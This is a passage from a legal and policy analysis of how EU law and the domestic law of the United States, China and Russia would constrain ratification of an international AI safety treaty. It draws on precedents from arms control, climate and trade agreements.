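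The AI Convention lets each party choose whether to apply its rules to national security activities. Britain or Japan could do so, and either could raise the subject at the Conference of the Parties. The Council of the European Union took a stricter position in its decision to conclude the convention. It treats these activities as excluded from the convention's scope (recital 4) and tells the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on them in the conference.

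This restriction matters because only the EU is a party, so the member states have no seats of their own. Suppose Ukraine asked the conference to discuss intelligence services that buy AI from companies the convention covers. The Commission would have to stay silent, and a French official accompanying it would be part of the EU delegation, with no separate right to answer for France. No government there would speak for the EU's inhabitants on the subject, and the member states could reply only in the Committee of Ministers.

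### Arms treaties that admit only states

The EU is not a party to most arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is open only to states, and all 27 EU members belong to it. It also bars parties from exporting certain toxic chemicals to countries outside it. Trade policy is an exclusive EU competence, so the EU's regulation on dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses) requires national authorities to license these chemicals. International inspectors, however, deal directly with each country when they visit chemical plants, whereas an EU inspectorate is also involved at nuclear sites.

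The Arms Trade Treaty forbids governments, among other things, to approve arms exports that they know would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. During the UN negotiations of 2012 and 2013, the EU asked for a clause that would let regional organisations join, so that it could become a party itself. China objected. EU countries had refused to sell it arms since 1989, when its army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. The text that the UN General Assembly adopted on 2 April 2013 is open only to states.

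Because parts of the treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence, the member states needed the EU's permission to join. On 27 May 2013, a week before the treaty opened for signature, the Council authorised them to sign it in the interests of the Union. Ratification required a second authorisation, which the Council gave on 3 March 2014 with the European Parliament's consent. That authorisation covered only matters within exclusive competence, and each government acted in its own right on everything else.

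The permission came nine months after the treaty opened for signature, and ratifications followed quickly. On 2 April 2014, 17 EU members deposited theirs, about a third of the 50 needed for the treaty to enter into force, which it did that December.

The weakness of the method is that each country also decides for itself whether to stay. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left. The EU had promoted the treaty around the world for years, but it had no power to make its own members stay, because how a country defends its border is a matter of national security. A government considering clause 5 of the example agreement would notice that each of the 27 EU members could withdraw separately.

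### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest thing to a negotiation on military AI is the long-running discussion among governments in Geneva about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. All 27 EU members are parties, and the EU has attended as an observer since 1995.

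*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how observer status itself became a problem in November 2026. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller meetings under the convention ended without adopting their agendas because Russia refused its consent unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted an assurance that the observers' session would stop if any party complained. As an observer, the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, which holds the presidency of the Council of the EU, called the Russian terms "a prospective veto", and the United States and Britain also objected.

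The convention's review conference opened three days later, and Russia blocked the agenda there too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the dispute over procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

Austria, Belgium and Ireland had joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

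According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by about two in the morning on the last night of the conference the draft had lost the commitment to a binding text that the majority wanted. Russia reportedly still rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase was gone. Under the mandate that the parties approved on 21 November, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

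Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the conference's outcome a significant step forward in a press release (reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The critics have the better case, since either Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as it could this year.

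EU law did not cause this failure. The member states could speak and decide for themselves, and three of them led the push for a treaty. Even if the EU had been a full party, Russia and the United States would still have had their vetoes. But Russia used the EU's unusual status to start a procedural dispute, which took up time in a conference of only five days.

If the experts produce a binding protocol, EU members will ratify it individually. They will probably need the Council's authorisation for any part that restricts exports, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty.

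### One model, two customers

Clause 5 of the example agreement is broader than any proposal under discussion in Geneva, because it covers the training, testing and inspection of military models as well as their use in major operations.

Suppose a French company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to banks and hospitals. The French defence ministry licenses the model and receives a copy of the weights. It retrains the copy on classified documents and removes the safeguards that make the model refuse questions about explosives and cyberattacks, because its officers need those answers. It then runs the copy on its own servers to help plan operations.

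| Promise under the example agreement | Who could make it | What other parties could not be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| The company registers the original training run | The EU, building on the AI Act | Little, since the company trained the model for sale |
| The company's version passes safety tests | The EU, through a new law that makes the tests a condition of sale | Whether the tests missed something, as with any model |
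| The ministry's retrained copy passes safety tests | France | Whether anyone outside the ministry sees the results |
| A human decides before a major operation | France for its own forces; the 27 governments, acting unanimously, for an EU military mission | What happens in joint operations with countries outside the agreement |
| Inspectors may examine the ministry's servers | France | How much France withholds as secret |

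The gap in oversight opens when the ministry takes its copy of the model. Until then the company has to answer to the AI Office, but afterwards the ministry answers only to the French state. No rule obliges either side to tell the other what it knows. The EU could truthfully certify that the model had passed its tests while the most dangerous version, with its safeguards removed, ran on a military network that no EU official had ever seen.

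The EU might try to narrow the gap by requiring developers to report every delivery of model weights to a defence customer. The Privacy International judgment gives some support for imposing such a duty on developers. France could invoke Article 346, arguing that the reports would reveal what its armed forces were working on. It would have to justify the secrecy, but its case would be much stronger than Finland's was over customs duties.

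Nuclear law offers a better precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state without nuclear weapons use nuclear material in submarine reactors, a military but non-explosive use. The standard inspection agreement lets the state withdraw this material from inspection, but the state must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. Inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. An AI treaty could likewise require each government to report the number and sizes of the registered models its armed forces had taken over, without disclosing how the models were used. These figures would be less informative than those for uranium, because a ministry can copy a model as often as it likes.

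Shared data centres would also cause trouble. If the ministry rented capacity from the company, commercial and classified work could run in the same building, perhaps on the same chips. Inspectors checking the commercial training run might then see military data. France would have to either keep them out of a site that the EU had promised to open or move its classified work elsewhere.

The EU has some influence over military AI because it can attach conditions to its own funding. The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, rules out support for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people. France remains free to develop such weapons with its own budget.

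EU member states can make their own binding promises about military AI, and a promise from France binds France as firmly as one from the EU would. Very few member states could train a frontier model for their armed forces, so on large secret training runs the United States and China might be satisfied with commitments from France, Germany and perhaps two or three others.

Retraining a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so any of the 27 defence ministries could do what the French one does in the example. If 26 governments accepted clause 5 and one refused, the company could sell its model to that country's army too. France would have to rely on a security exception to the EU's free movement rules to stop the sale. To guard against this kind of risk, the other parties would need all 27 governments to sign, ratify and stay in.

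## Legal limits in the United States, China and Russia

On 24 September 1996 the United States, China and Russia signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty cannot take effect until all three, along with other listed states, ratify it. The United States and China have never done so, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in October 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023.

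EU law played no part in this. These countries' legal limits also matter more to an AI safety treaty than the EU's, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models. A willing government could remove some of these limits by passing a law or, at worst, amending its constitution. In other cases, the law allows a government to make the commitment, but the government does not want to.

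### Sixty-seven senators

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since 1967, so a treaty needs votes from both. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of two-thirds. The convention drew heavily on American law, and its supporters argued that the country would hardly have to change anything. A treaty that stopped American companies from training models would require much bigger changes.

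The alternative is an executive agreement. According to ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, American constitutional law reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that two-thirds of the Senate have approved. International law applies the word to any binding agreement between states, so foreign governments can hold the United States to an executive agreement as firmly as to a treaty. Congress authorised postal agreements with other countries as early as 1792, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that presidents now conclude executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties.

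Congress can approve an executive agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the US trade pact with Mexico and Canada. This route is only slightly easier than a treaty, because opponents can usually delay a bill in the Senate until 60 senators vote to end debate. An AI agreement would therefore need 60 senators and a majority of the House, instead of the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty when all 100 vote.

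A president can also conclude an agreement alone, but only within his existing powers. A 1961 statute forbids him to commit the country to limiting its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. This ban would probably cover clause 5 of the example agreement. He must also report his agreements to Congress. The Case Act originally gave the secretary of state 60 days after an executive agreement took effect to submit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. Since 2023 the act has also covered important non-binding instruments, so a written understanding with China on AI would probably have to go to Congress, although Congress would not have to vote on it.

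Agreements that a president makes alone are easy to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again in January 2026. Senate approval gives limited protection, because presidents also leave treaties that have it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, and Trump did the same with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. An act of Congress that put an AI agreement into American law would be harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal it.

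### An international judgment in Texas

Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may have no effect in American courts. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. Nobody had told him after his arrest that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although a treaty on consular relations requires this. Mexico sued the United States before the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to review the convictions of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans, even if state law barred the prisoners from raising the issue so late. In February 2005 President Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

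The Supreme Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes legislation to carry it out, or if the treaty's text shows that its makers meant courts to apply it directly. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments of the International Court of Justice. Roberts read this as a promise of future action by governments and legislatures, which judges could not enforce. The president could not turn that promise into law either, because that is the job of Congress. The administration pointed out that earlier presidents had settled foreign claims by executive agreement, with the courts' approval. Roberts replied that those cases covered a narrow, long-standing practice that nobody had used before to reopen criminal convictions in state courts.

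Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*, some international lawyers agreed with the dissenting judges that the treaties bound Texas directly. The majority had a good answer on one point, since Medellín's lawyers could not name a single country whose courts treated judgments of the International Court of Justice as binding. The American rule is therefore fairly ordinary. It matters more for an AI treaty only because so many training runs take place in the United States.

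If the tribunal in clause 6 ordered a halt to a training run in Texas and no American statute backed the order, the company could resist it in court, as a British developer could. Congress could prevent this with a statute requiring federal courts to enforce the tribunal's orders. It has passed a similar statute for arbitration awards to foreign investors, but that statute covers only the payment of money. The Supreme Court noted in Medellín's case that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order private parties to do something or to stop, and an order to halt a training run is of that type.

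### The chemicals on the letterbox

A treaty that covers matters reserved to the American states can face legal challenges. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds, which Congress had passed to carry out a treaty that Britain signed on behalf of Canada. Missouri had argued that hunting was a matter for the states. The Court held that a valid treaty lets Congress pass laws that it might otherwise have no power to pass.

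The Supreme Court had a chance to overturn that rule in *Bond v. United States*, decided in June 2014. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals on the car and letterbox of a woman who was expecting a child by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six avoided the constitutional question by holding that a court should not read a law based on a treaty as covering local crimes, which the states normally punish, unless Congress has clearly said so. The other three thought the law unconstitutional as applied to Bond.

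Bond v. United States is a smaller threat to an AI treaty than the three justices' separate opinions suggest. Training frontier models is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without relying on a treaty. Small, local cases would be harder. For example, a prosecutor would need a statute that explicitly covered private individuals to charge a hobbyist in Ohio with keeping 20 H100 chips in a garage, four more than the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

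Under the chemical weapons law, foreign inspectors need a warrant if a site's owner refuses to let them in, and the president may refuse an inspection that he thinks could threaten national security. The convention itself gives governments no such right. The Senate added a condition that samples taken in the United States may not leave the country for analysis. Congress could pass a similar law for clause 4 of the example agreement within a year or two, as it did for chemicals. But if China and Russia copied the national security exemption, each could keep inspectors out of the laboratories that the others most wanted to see.

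### Why companies became optional in the AI Convention

The limits on presidential power have already shaped one AI treaty. During the talks on the AI Convention, the Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a party opted out. The Americans insisted that it cover companies only if a party chose to include them. According to Hoxtell, they made it clear from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI at all, and Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The Americans did accept rules for companies working on behalf of public bodies, because Congress had already given the government authority over those companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the Americans.

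The National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* recounts that the Commission tried a compromise that would have let parties exempt companies from some duties for a limited time, but it failed. The final text applies in full to public authorities and their contractors. For all other companies, each party must still address the risks in some way and declare whether it will apply the convention's principles or take other measures. The Commission secured this declaration requirement. Parties can change their declarations at any time.

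The American legal argument was valid but incomplete. If Biden had ratified a treaty that covered companies, he would have promised something that only Congress could deliver. But the administration also had a political reason to prefer an opt-in, which would let it avoid openly exempting American companies from a human rights treaty. And it already had some legal power over companies. In October 2023 Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

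Trump has since gone much further than Biden did. In June 2026 he issued an executive order on AI under which developers join a nominally voluntary framework. The same month, his administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models made by the American company Anthropic, which forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls the result the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, run in near secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. That is an opponent's description, but the export controls are a fact, and they suggest that presidential power over developers depends partly on what a president is prepared to try. On this basis Trump could carry out much of clause 2 immediately. His treaty partners could not rely on it, because a developer might persuade a court that the statutes do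 not give him this power, and the next president could drop the arrangement.

State laws are a further complication. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes developers of the largest models publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and New York adopted a similar one that December. Trump wanted a single national policy, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. His order of December 2025 therefore told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and officials to prepare a federal law that would override them. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and by late 2026 Congress had still not settled how far federal rules should displace state rules.

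A ratified treaty with a federal law behind it would override conflicting state laws. Without the federal law, Medellín's case suggests that state law would prevail. In that case, if the treaty required governments to keep reports of dangerous incidents confidential during an investigation and California law required their publication, a California court would order publication and the United States would be in breach. Senators who wanted to protect state AI laws would also have a reason to vote against the treaty, and 34 votes would be enough to block it.

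### China: a quick procedure and few outside judges

China's formal procedure for ratifying treaties is rarely the obstacle. The State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. A 1990 law lists these, including any treaty that conflicts with an existing Chinese statute. The Communist Party controls both bodies, and the Standing Committee is not known to have refused a treaty that the party leadership wanted. Under the same procedure, China approved the founding agreement of its World AI Cooperation Organisation four months after signing it, but has yet to ratify the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, which it signed in 1998.

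Some Chinese statutes would conflict with clause 4. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 forbids carrying out treaties in ways that harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. That law would be no defence under international law, but an official who wanted to turn inspectors away could cite it at home. The Standing Committee could amend either law quickly. China lets international inspectors into its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject foreign inspection in principle.

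China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it usually enters reservations to treaty clauses that would send disputes there. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows no such reservations, but it lets parties exclude certain subjects from compulsory procedures. In 2006 China excluded maritime boundaries, military activities and some others. The Philippines began an arbitration against China in 2013, framing its claims to avoid these exclusions. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled mostly for the Philippines, and China declared the award null and void.

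The World Trade Organization is the main exception. China accepted its compulsory dispute system on joining in 2001, as a condition of gaining access to markets that it badly wanted. It has lost many cases and has usually changed the measures concerned. In 2020, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, China joined the EU and others in a substitute appeal system. An AI treaty that gave China licensed access to advanced chips under clause 3 might offer a comparable reward, but a tribunal able to stop a training run would affect national security far more than one ruling on tariffs.

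The international bodies that China starts have weaker powers. In May 2025 it gathered more than 30 countries in Hong Kong to found an international organisation for mediation, which can handle a dispute only if the parties agree. The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which focuses on capacity building, fits the same pattern. The Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators saw the AI partnerships formed with 28 countries in Shanghai in July as a reason Washington wanted to talk.

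Xi and Biden agreed on an official AI dialogue between China and the United States in San Francisco in November 2023, and the two teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Its first meeting took place in September within the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The White House calls the series the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

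The recent diplomacy between the United States and China has not needed a vote in either country. The September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but governments normally use memoranda for commitments they do not mean to be legally binding. Another round of the AI dialogue was due in November, but neither government appears to have published the results by early December.

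An informal agreement appeals to the American and Chinese governments, which would find ratification hard for opposite reasons. It would let Trump avoid the Senate and Xi avoid outside judges. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked in September whether talks with the Americans were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He said that the UN should remain the main channel. China has a veto in the Security Council, and General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding.

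### Russia: a constitutional court that can say no

Russia has gone furthest in creating legal grounds for refusing to carry out international rulings. In July 2015 its Constitutional Court held that Russia need not carry out a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that conflicts with the Russian constitution. A December 2015 law let the government ask the Constitutional Court to declare such a judgment impossible to execute.

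The government used this power against Strasbourg twice. The first case, in 2016, concerned prisoners' right to vote, which Strasbourg had defended and the Russian constitution expressly denies. The conflict was real, but the judges still suggested ways for parliament to narrow it. In the second case, Strasbourg had ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up over tax claims. No article of the constitution forbade payment, but in January 2017 the Constitutional Court found that it would violate constitutional principles of fairness and equality. The ruling allowed the government to present a refusal to pay as obedience to the law.

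Constitutional amendments in 2020 extended the rule beyond human rights. Under Article 79, Russia does not carry out an interstate body's decision if it is based on interpreting a treaty in a way that conflicts with the Russian constitution. Under Article 125, the Constitutional Court decides when this is the case, and it can also block foreign and international court rulings and arbitration awards against Russia. These provisions would clearly cover the tribunal in clause 6. An ordinary statute could not exempt the tribunal, so the Russian parliament and regions would have to amend the constitution again to do so.

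In practice, the legal change mattered less than Russia's political break with the Council of Europe. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, six months after its expulsion from the Council. On that day, 17,450 applications against Russia were pending in Strasbourg, and Russia had not fully carried out 2,129 judgments and decisions, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). Two rulings by the Constitutional Court cannot account for the unfinished cases, most of which raised no constitutional question. Russia remains legally obliged to implement the judgments and decisions. In June 2022 its parliament passed a law under which Russia would ignore Strasbourg judgments that took effect after the middle of March.

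Russian consent to inspection is just as fragile. American inspectors visited Russian bases for years under New START, the treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The visits stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume.

### The German comparison

When the Russian judges claimed the final say over Strasbourg judgments in 2015, they cited a German precedent. Kazim Görgülü had won a Strasbourg judgment in 2004 over access to his son, who lived with foster parents, and a German regional court disregarded it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that German judges must take Strasbourg judgments into account but may depart from them in exceptional cases to protect basic principles of the constitution. It then overturned the regional court's decision for not taking the judgment seriously enough, which gave Görgülü a fresh hearing.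 The Russian court used a similar principle to excuse the state from paying a Strasbourg award.

The same German court acts as a check on the EU, much as the Court of Justice acted as a check on the UN in the Kadi case. Since 1974 it has claimed the power to test EU law against German fundamental rights, and it later added tests for whether EU bodies have exceeded their powers or infringed the core of the German constitution. In May 2020 it ruled for the first time that EU bodies had exceeded their powers. The Court of Justice had approved a bond-buying programme by the European Central Bank, and the German judges held that neither the programme nor the approval bound Germany until the bank showed that it had weighed the economic side effects. The bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against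 Germany in 2021 and closed them six months later.

German judges can delay a treaty as well. In 2017 a German lawyer challenged the law approving the European patent court. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in February 2020 because the treaty transferred judicial powers, which required a two-thirds majority of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. About 35 members had been present for the vote. The Bundestag voted again with the proper majority that November, and the court rejected further complaints in 2021. The 2017 complaint held up German ratification for about four years, and the patent court could not open without Germany.

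An AI tribunal with power over German companies would invite a similar complaint, even if the Court of Justice had already approved it. The German obstacle is at least predictable, because the judges publish their tests. A government that wants the treaty can usually meet those tests by holding another vote or adding a safeguard.

### Law or unwillingness

The two causes are easiest to separate in China, where one leadership controls both the treaty and the statutes that would carry it out. They are harder to separate in the United States, where a president may want an agreement and Congress may not. The table counts an obstacle as legal if existing law would stop a president or government that wanted to comply. The entries are estimates because no government has taken a position on the example agreement.

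| Clause | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration of training runs | Law. Congress has not required it, but could. | Unwillingness to share the register. Regulators can already demand the data. | Law. An ordinary statute would be enough. |
| 2. Safety tests before release | Law. Current controls rest on disputed presidential powers, which Congress could confirm. | Unwillingness to let foreigners set the pass mark. Regulators already review public chatbots before release. | Law. An ordinary statute would be enough. |
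| 3. Chip exports | Unwillingness to license the best chips to China. The president already has the power. | Unwillingness to refuse chips to friendly countries outside the treaty. Its export control law would allow it. | Little of either. Russia makes no advanced AI chips and would gain a legal supply. |
| 4. Inspection | Both. Congress could provide for warrants, as it did for chemical plants, but would probably keep a security exemption. | Mostly unwillingness. The legislature could amend the data laws quickly. | Unwillingness, as with nuclear bases since 2022. |
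| 5. Military and intelligence uses | Both. Limits on weapons need a treaty or an act of Congress, and the armed forces would resist inspection. | Unwillingness to go beyond a general statement on human decisions. | Unwillingness, as at the Geneva weapons talks. |
| 6. Tribunal | Both. Congress could make orders enforceable in American courts, but has never done so for an order to halt private activity. | Unwillingness, on the evidence of the South China Sea case. | Both. Only a constitutional amendment would remove the Constitutional Court's veto. |

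## Ways round the obstacles, and what each costs

Legislatures could remove some of the obstacles to the example agreement by passing a statute. Drafters can avoid many of the others through the wording of the treaty, as governments have done for decades. Such wording usually weakens part of the treaty, so negotiators must decide which parts of an AI agreement they can best do without.

### Treaties that admit the EU beside its members

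A regional organisation clause lets a body such as the EU become a party and sets out how it shares votes and duties with its members. *Annex IX. Participation by International Organizations* of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a detailed example. An organisation that joins must declare which subjects its members have transferred to it. It has rights and duties only on those subjects, and its members answer for the rest. Any other party may ask whether the organisation or its members are responsible for a particular matter. If they do not reply within a reasonable time, or contradict one another, each is liable for the whole of any breach.

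Under this rule, the EU and Germany could not avoid responsibility for an unregistered training run in Germany by blaming each other. If neither accepted it, both would bear it. The Court of Justice should have little objection, because the EU and its members would decide for themselves which of them was responsible, and no outside body would rule on their powers.

Annex IX also allows the organisation to join only if a majority of its members do, and its entry may not increase the votes its members would have had. The organisation's duties under the convention prevail over its founding treaty. But the Court of Justice ranks the EU's international agreements below the EU's founding treaties, so a partner could not count on EU judges to apply that provision.

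The Paris Agreement on climate change has a more flexible clause, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015). An organisation may join before any of its members. On matters within its powers, it casts as many votes as it has members that are parties, and it cannot vote if any of them votes separately. If the EU joined alone under this formula, it would have no votes, so its demand for 27 votes under the AI Convention needs different wording.

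### Five days in 2016

The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 ratifications to take effect, from parties producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The United States and China joined on 3 September 2016. By the end of that month 61 countries had ratified, but they produced only about 48 per cent of emissions. The EU had campaigned for the agreement but had not yet ratified it, and risked attending the parties' first meeting as an observer.

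Ministers agreed on 30 September that the EU would ratify immediately. The European Parliament consented on 4 October, and the EU deposited its ratification the next day, according to the timeline in the Council of the European Union's *The Paris Agreement*. Only seven of the 28 member states had finished their own procedures, and they deposited their ratifications at the same time as the EU. The European Commission's *EU triggers entry into force of global climate agreement* (2016) credited these ratifications with bringing the agreement into force on 4 November, though other countries had also joined that week.

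The EU and its members normally deposit their ratifications of a mixed agreement together, which means waiting for the slowest parliament. For the Paris Agreement, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/1841* (2016) told the remaining members only to "endeavour" to ratify at the same time or as soon as possible afterwards. The last, the Czech Republic, ratified a year later. In a statement on 30 September, the European Commission (2016) recalled critics who had said that "we had too many hoops to jump through". The EU's rules had not changed, but governments now had a deadline they cared about.

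To ratify this quickly, the EU committed to a joint target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent by 2030 before its members had agreed how to share the cut. They settled the national shares in a regulation in May 2018. The delay did little harm because the target was 14 years away and each party to the Paris Agreement chooses its own. An AI treaty would leave less room for such a delay, because somebody would have to register training runs from the first day.

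### Member states that ratify for the EU

Some treaties admit only states. The European Community therefore could not join the 1990 convention on safety in the use of chemicals at work, adopted by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The Commission claimed that the Community had exclusive competence over the convention, and most of the governments in the case disagreed. In *Opinion 2/91* (1993), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that the Community shared competence with the member states, and that it could act "through the medium of the Member States acting jointly in the Community's interest".

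Drafters can also use the reasoning on shared competence. The Community's directives on workers' safety set minimum standards, as did the convention. A government could comply with both by applying the stricter rule, so the convention did not affect those directives. It did affect the labelling rules, which the Community had harmonised in detail. An AI treaty that set only minimum standards would leave member states freer to sign, but only where EU law also sets minimums. The AI Act mostly harmonises fully, so this method would help little with models on the market.

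Member states that ratify a treaty on the EU's behalf carry the legal risk. According to ILO documents summarised in the opinion, member states alone would be liable for a breach, even if a Community measure adopted by majority vote caused it. If the EU relaxed its registration rules, Denmark could therefore breach an AI treaty because of a law it had voted against.

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which helps police obtain electronic evidence from abroad, shows how slow this route can be. The Council authorised the member states to sign it in April 2022. In February 2023 it authorised them to ratify it "in the interest of the Union" (decision reproduced in EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)719*, 2023). An annex to the decision lists the reservations and declarations that each state must make to keep the protocol compatible with EU law (Wahl,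 *Council Frames Ratification of CoE E-evidence Treaty by EU Member States*, 2023).

The decision permits ratification but does not require it. The protocol needs five ratifications (Global Security Mag, 2022), and by November 2026 it had four, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Of the 22 EU members that had signed, only Hungary had ratified. The EU's own law on electronic evidence, which began to apply in August 2026, probably kept justice ministries busy and made the protocol less urgent. The EU used the same kind of decision for the Arms Trade Treaty, and 17 members ratified that treaty on a single day, so the method itself does not explain the delay.

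### Who may invite the members in

A dispute about food and drink names settled which institution may start the process of authorising member states to join a treaty alongside the EU. The Lisbon Agreement of 1958, which protects names linked to a place of origin, was open only to states, and seven EU members had joined. A new version, the Geneva Act, also admitted organisations. In July 2018 the Commission proposed that the EU join alone. The Council approved the EU's accession in October 2019 but added an article allowing any interested member state to join too.

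The Commission sued the Council and won in November 2022, in Case C-24/20. The Council may amend a Commission proposal by unanimity, but it may not change the proposal's subject or defeat its purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the Council had broken this rule by replacing the Commission's political choice, that the EU alone should join the treaty, with its own. The Council had argued that the EU needed its member states to join too in order to have votes in the treaty's assembly. The Court replied that international difficulties did not entitle the Council to override the Commission's choice.

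Under this ruling, the Council cannot use its fallback on the AI Convention without a Commission proposal. The Commission may be open to a compromise. According to a document published by the Austrian Parliament, it would have accepted the seven states already in the older agreement joining the Geneva Act. It might similarly agree to let only the few countries that host large developers join an AI treaty, though a government left out would probably object.

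### Splitting a treaty or applying it early

Negotiators can put everything the EU may approve alone into one agreement and leave the rest for another, as the EU did with Singapore and later with Mercosur. The European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) explains that the broad partnership agreement with Mercosur needs unanimity in the Council and ratification by all 27 member states, while the interim trade agreement needs only a qualified majority in the Council and the Parliament's consent because it is limited to matters within the EU's exclusive competence. The interim agreement will lapse when the partnership agreement takes effect.

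The Council approved the signing of the EU–Mercosur interim agreement on 9 January 2026. Twelve days later, Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on both texts, which put its own vote on consent on hold (MercoPress, 2026). The request did not prevent provisional application, which lets parties follow a treaty before it enters into force. On 27 February the Commission announced that it would go ahead with provisional application (White & Case, *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion*, 2026).

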